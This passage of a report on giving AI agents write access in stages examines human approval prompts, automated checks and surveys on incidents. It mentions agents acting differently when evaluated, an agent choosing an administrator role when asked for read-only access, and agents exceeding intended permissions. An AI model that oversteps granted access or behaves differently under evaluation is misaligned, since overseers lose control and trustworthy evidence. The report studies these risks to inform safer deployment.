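The model may also have changed. Vercel's server had no deployment tool for more than eleven months, and developers replaced their leading models several times in that period. Evidence about how an old model handled tickets applies only loosely to its successor. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and a model could mistake a heavily restricted pilot for an evaluation.

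An agent setting up a read-only stage can choose permissions that are too broad. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. An automated check caught the mismatch. A company that lets an agent configure its own next stage, or another agent's, should have someone compare the permissions requested with those granted.

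Proposed writes avoid part of this problem, as do trials in a copy of the real system. The agencies recommend evaluating agents at several levels of autonomy and with different tools. The support assistant could have full write access to a duplicate ticket system filled with old tickets. Staff would then see what changes it makes and how it responds to a failed call before it can change a customer's record.

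### What human approval catches

The usual second stage is to let the agent write but have a person approve each action. The best data on this comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. A high approval rate is fine as long as people stop the rare dangerous action, since most actions are harmless and people should approve them.

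Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

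The automated check in Anthropic's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped only six that it had allowed, so using both would have caught 943, barely more than the automated check alone.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so an engineer running a live database may look more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify a new default for its own product. Clearly dangerous commands are also the easiest for an automated check to recognize. Even if real employees did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

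Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the sample left out unflagged sessions.

These figures are discouraging for the support assistant, which makes roughly 360 approval requests a day. If the employee's attention declined as the testers' did, the employee would be catching about one dangerous action in 20 by the time most of those requests arrived.

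Users also turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either run Claude Code in a mode that skips permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. In such cases the agent gains autonomy because someone is tired of approving requests, whereas a staged rollout is supposed to grant autonomy based on evidence.

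Asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions may work better. When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of single requests. Many of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than danger, but they indicate that people read the plans. An employee who saw that the assistant planned to close 4,000 tickets as duplicates would be more likely to stop it than one who approved the closures one by one.

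Another option is to move the most serious approvals out of the conversation. WordPress VIP, a hosting service for large websites, pauses its agent before some sensitive writes and sends the user a link to a confirmation page in the browser. This takes more effort than clicking a familiar button, so it suits only rare actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

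### Surveys on permissions and incidents

Teleport (2026) reports that incidents were less common among organizations that limited AI permissions, as we would expect if narrow permissions make agents safer. In a December 2025 survey of 205 security and infrastructure leaders, 76% of organizations with over-privileged AI systems had experienced an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited AI to what each task required. Teleport sells access control and commissioned the survey from Eleven Market Research.

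Its press release describes the gap as 4.5 times more incidents, but the percentages are shares of organizations with at least one incident. An organization with one incident therefore counts the same as an organization with 50.

Overall, 59% of respondents reported an incident. If every organization belonged to one of the two groups, that rate implies that about 71% were over-privileged and roughly 59 organizations had narrow permissions. About 10 of those with narrow permissions had an incident. The sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

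Other explanations are easier to find. In *2026 Research*, Teleport's own account of the results, Pitts (2026) splits the 59% into 35% with confirmed incidents and 24% that only suspected one. After an incident, an organization may discover that its agent had too much access, and then describe itself as over-privileged. An organization with few agents has fewer permissions to grant and fewer opportunities for incidents. Pitts also reports incident rates of 72% among organizations confident in their AI deployments and 33% among the rest, and suggests that the confident ones have probably deployed more complex agents. This difference in complexity could also explain part of the gap in incident rates between organizations with broad and narrow permissions.

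A second survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), found that 53% of organizations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions and that 47% had experienced an incident involving an agent in the past year. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, commissioned the survey. Respondents took hours or days to detect and respond to incidents, and an agent that can close 1,000 tickets an hour could close thousands in that time. Neither survey's figures separate read-only agents from those that write, so they are better evidence for least privilege in general than for starting with retrieval.

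### The cost of waiting

A long read-only stage has drawbacks. Staff who have to copy each of the assistant's suggestions into another system may conclude that it saves them little. Cloudflare's employees did ask for actions after using read-only tools. In customer support, where agents write unusually often, the lost benefit could be considerable. An impatient employee may also connect company data to a personal AI account that nobody has restricted. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* ranks personal accounts and unapproved applications among the five main AI risks for companies.

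A similar shift can happen inside an approved tool. If a connector cannot change a setting, a developer might tell the agent to use the command line instead. The agent would then have write access even though the company's records list the server as read-only.

The value lost by starting with a read-only assistant depends on the work. Suppose an employee spends ten minutes on a ticket, nine finding the facts and one sending the answer. An assistant that only reads and drafts can save most of the nine. If the job is to close 1,000 duplicate tickets, the same assistant saves much less, because a person still has to close each one. This is a reason to keep the read-only stage short for jobs that consist of many small, reversible changes, and longer where each change is serious.

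Companies can also introduce write access at different speeds for different teams. Cloudflare gives the example of one portal that offers finance staff only the read tools for the company's code, and another that offers engineers write tools as well.

Approved tools also have to be easier to use than the alternatives. At Cloudflare, one login command sets up the models, connectors and permissions, and Thakur and colleagues report that 60% of all employees used the internal AI coding tools. Starting with read-only access apparently did not deter most people, although they could also write code with those tools, and the figure excludes any use of unapproved tools. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare released controls on 14 August 2026 that let customers detect and block MCP connections that bypass an approved portal. Blocking stops employees from using those connections, but they still need a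 way to finish their work.

### How to compare the two approaches

None of these companies or survey sponsors reports a controlled comparison between teams that started with read-only access and teams that had write access from the start. A large company could run one as follows.

1. It matches teams that do similar work and had similar error rates before, then assigns them at random to three groups with the same connectors and the same model version.
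2. The first group's agents only read for three months and then receive contained writes, such as comments and changes to single fields. The second group's agents have those writes from the first day. The third group has no agent for three months and then starts with contained writes.
3. In every group, the agent can see the forbidden tools but a gateway blocks them. Each blocked call counts as a near miss.
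4. Reviewers who do not know a team's group grade the incidents and count the completed work, for instance tickets that stayed closed for 30 days. They subtract the time that staff spent on approvals and repairs.

The third group controls for timing. The first group starts writing three months after the second, and by then staff may have read about new attacks or the company may have fixed its servers. The first and third groups start writing on the same day, so any later difference between them should come from the reading stage. Comparing the first two groups over the full six months shows how many incidents waiting prevents and how much work it leaves undone. The company should also check each group's network traffic for unapproved tools, since the restricted teams have more reason to use them.

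Incidents are probably too rare for a trial at one company to show clearly whether starting with read-only access reduces them. Suppose 10% of limited-write teams have an incident during the trial, and starting with read-only access halves this to 5%. The trial would need about 430 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. By comparison, Cloudflare had 295 teams using AI tools in April.

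Near misses are more common than incidents, so a study that counts them needs fewer teams. If 40% of the teams in one group and 25% in the other had at least one near miss, about 150 teams per group would be enough to detect the difference. Near misses can stand in for incidents only if the same errors lead to both, and several companies would have to pool their results to check that.
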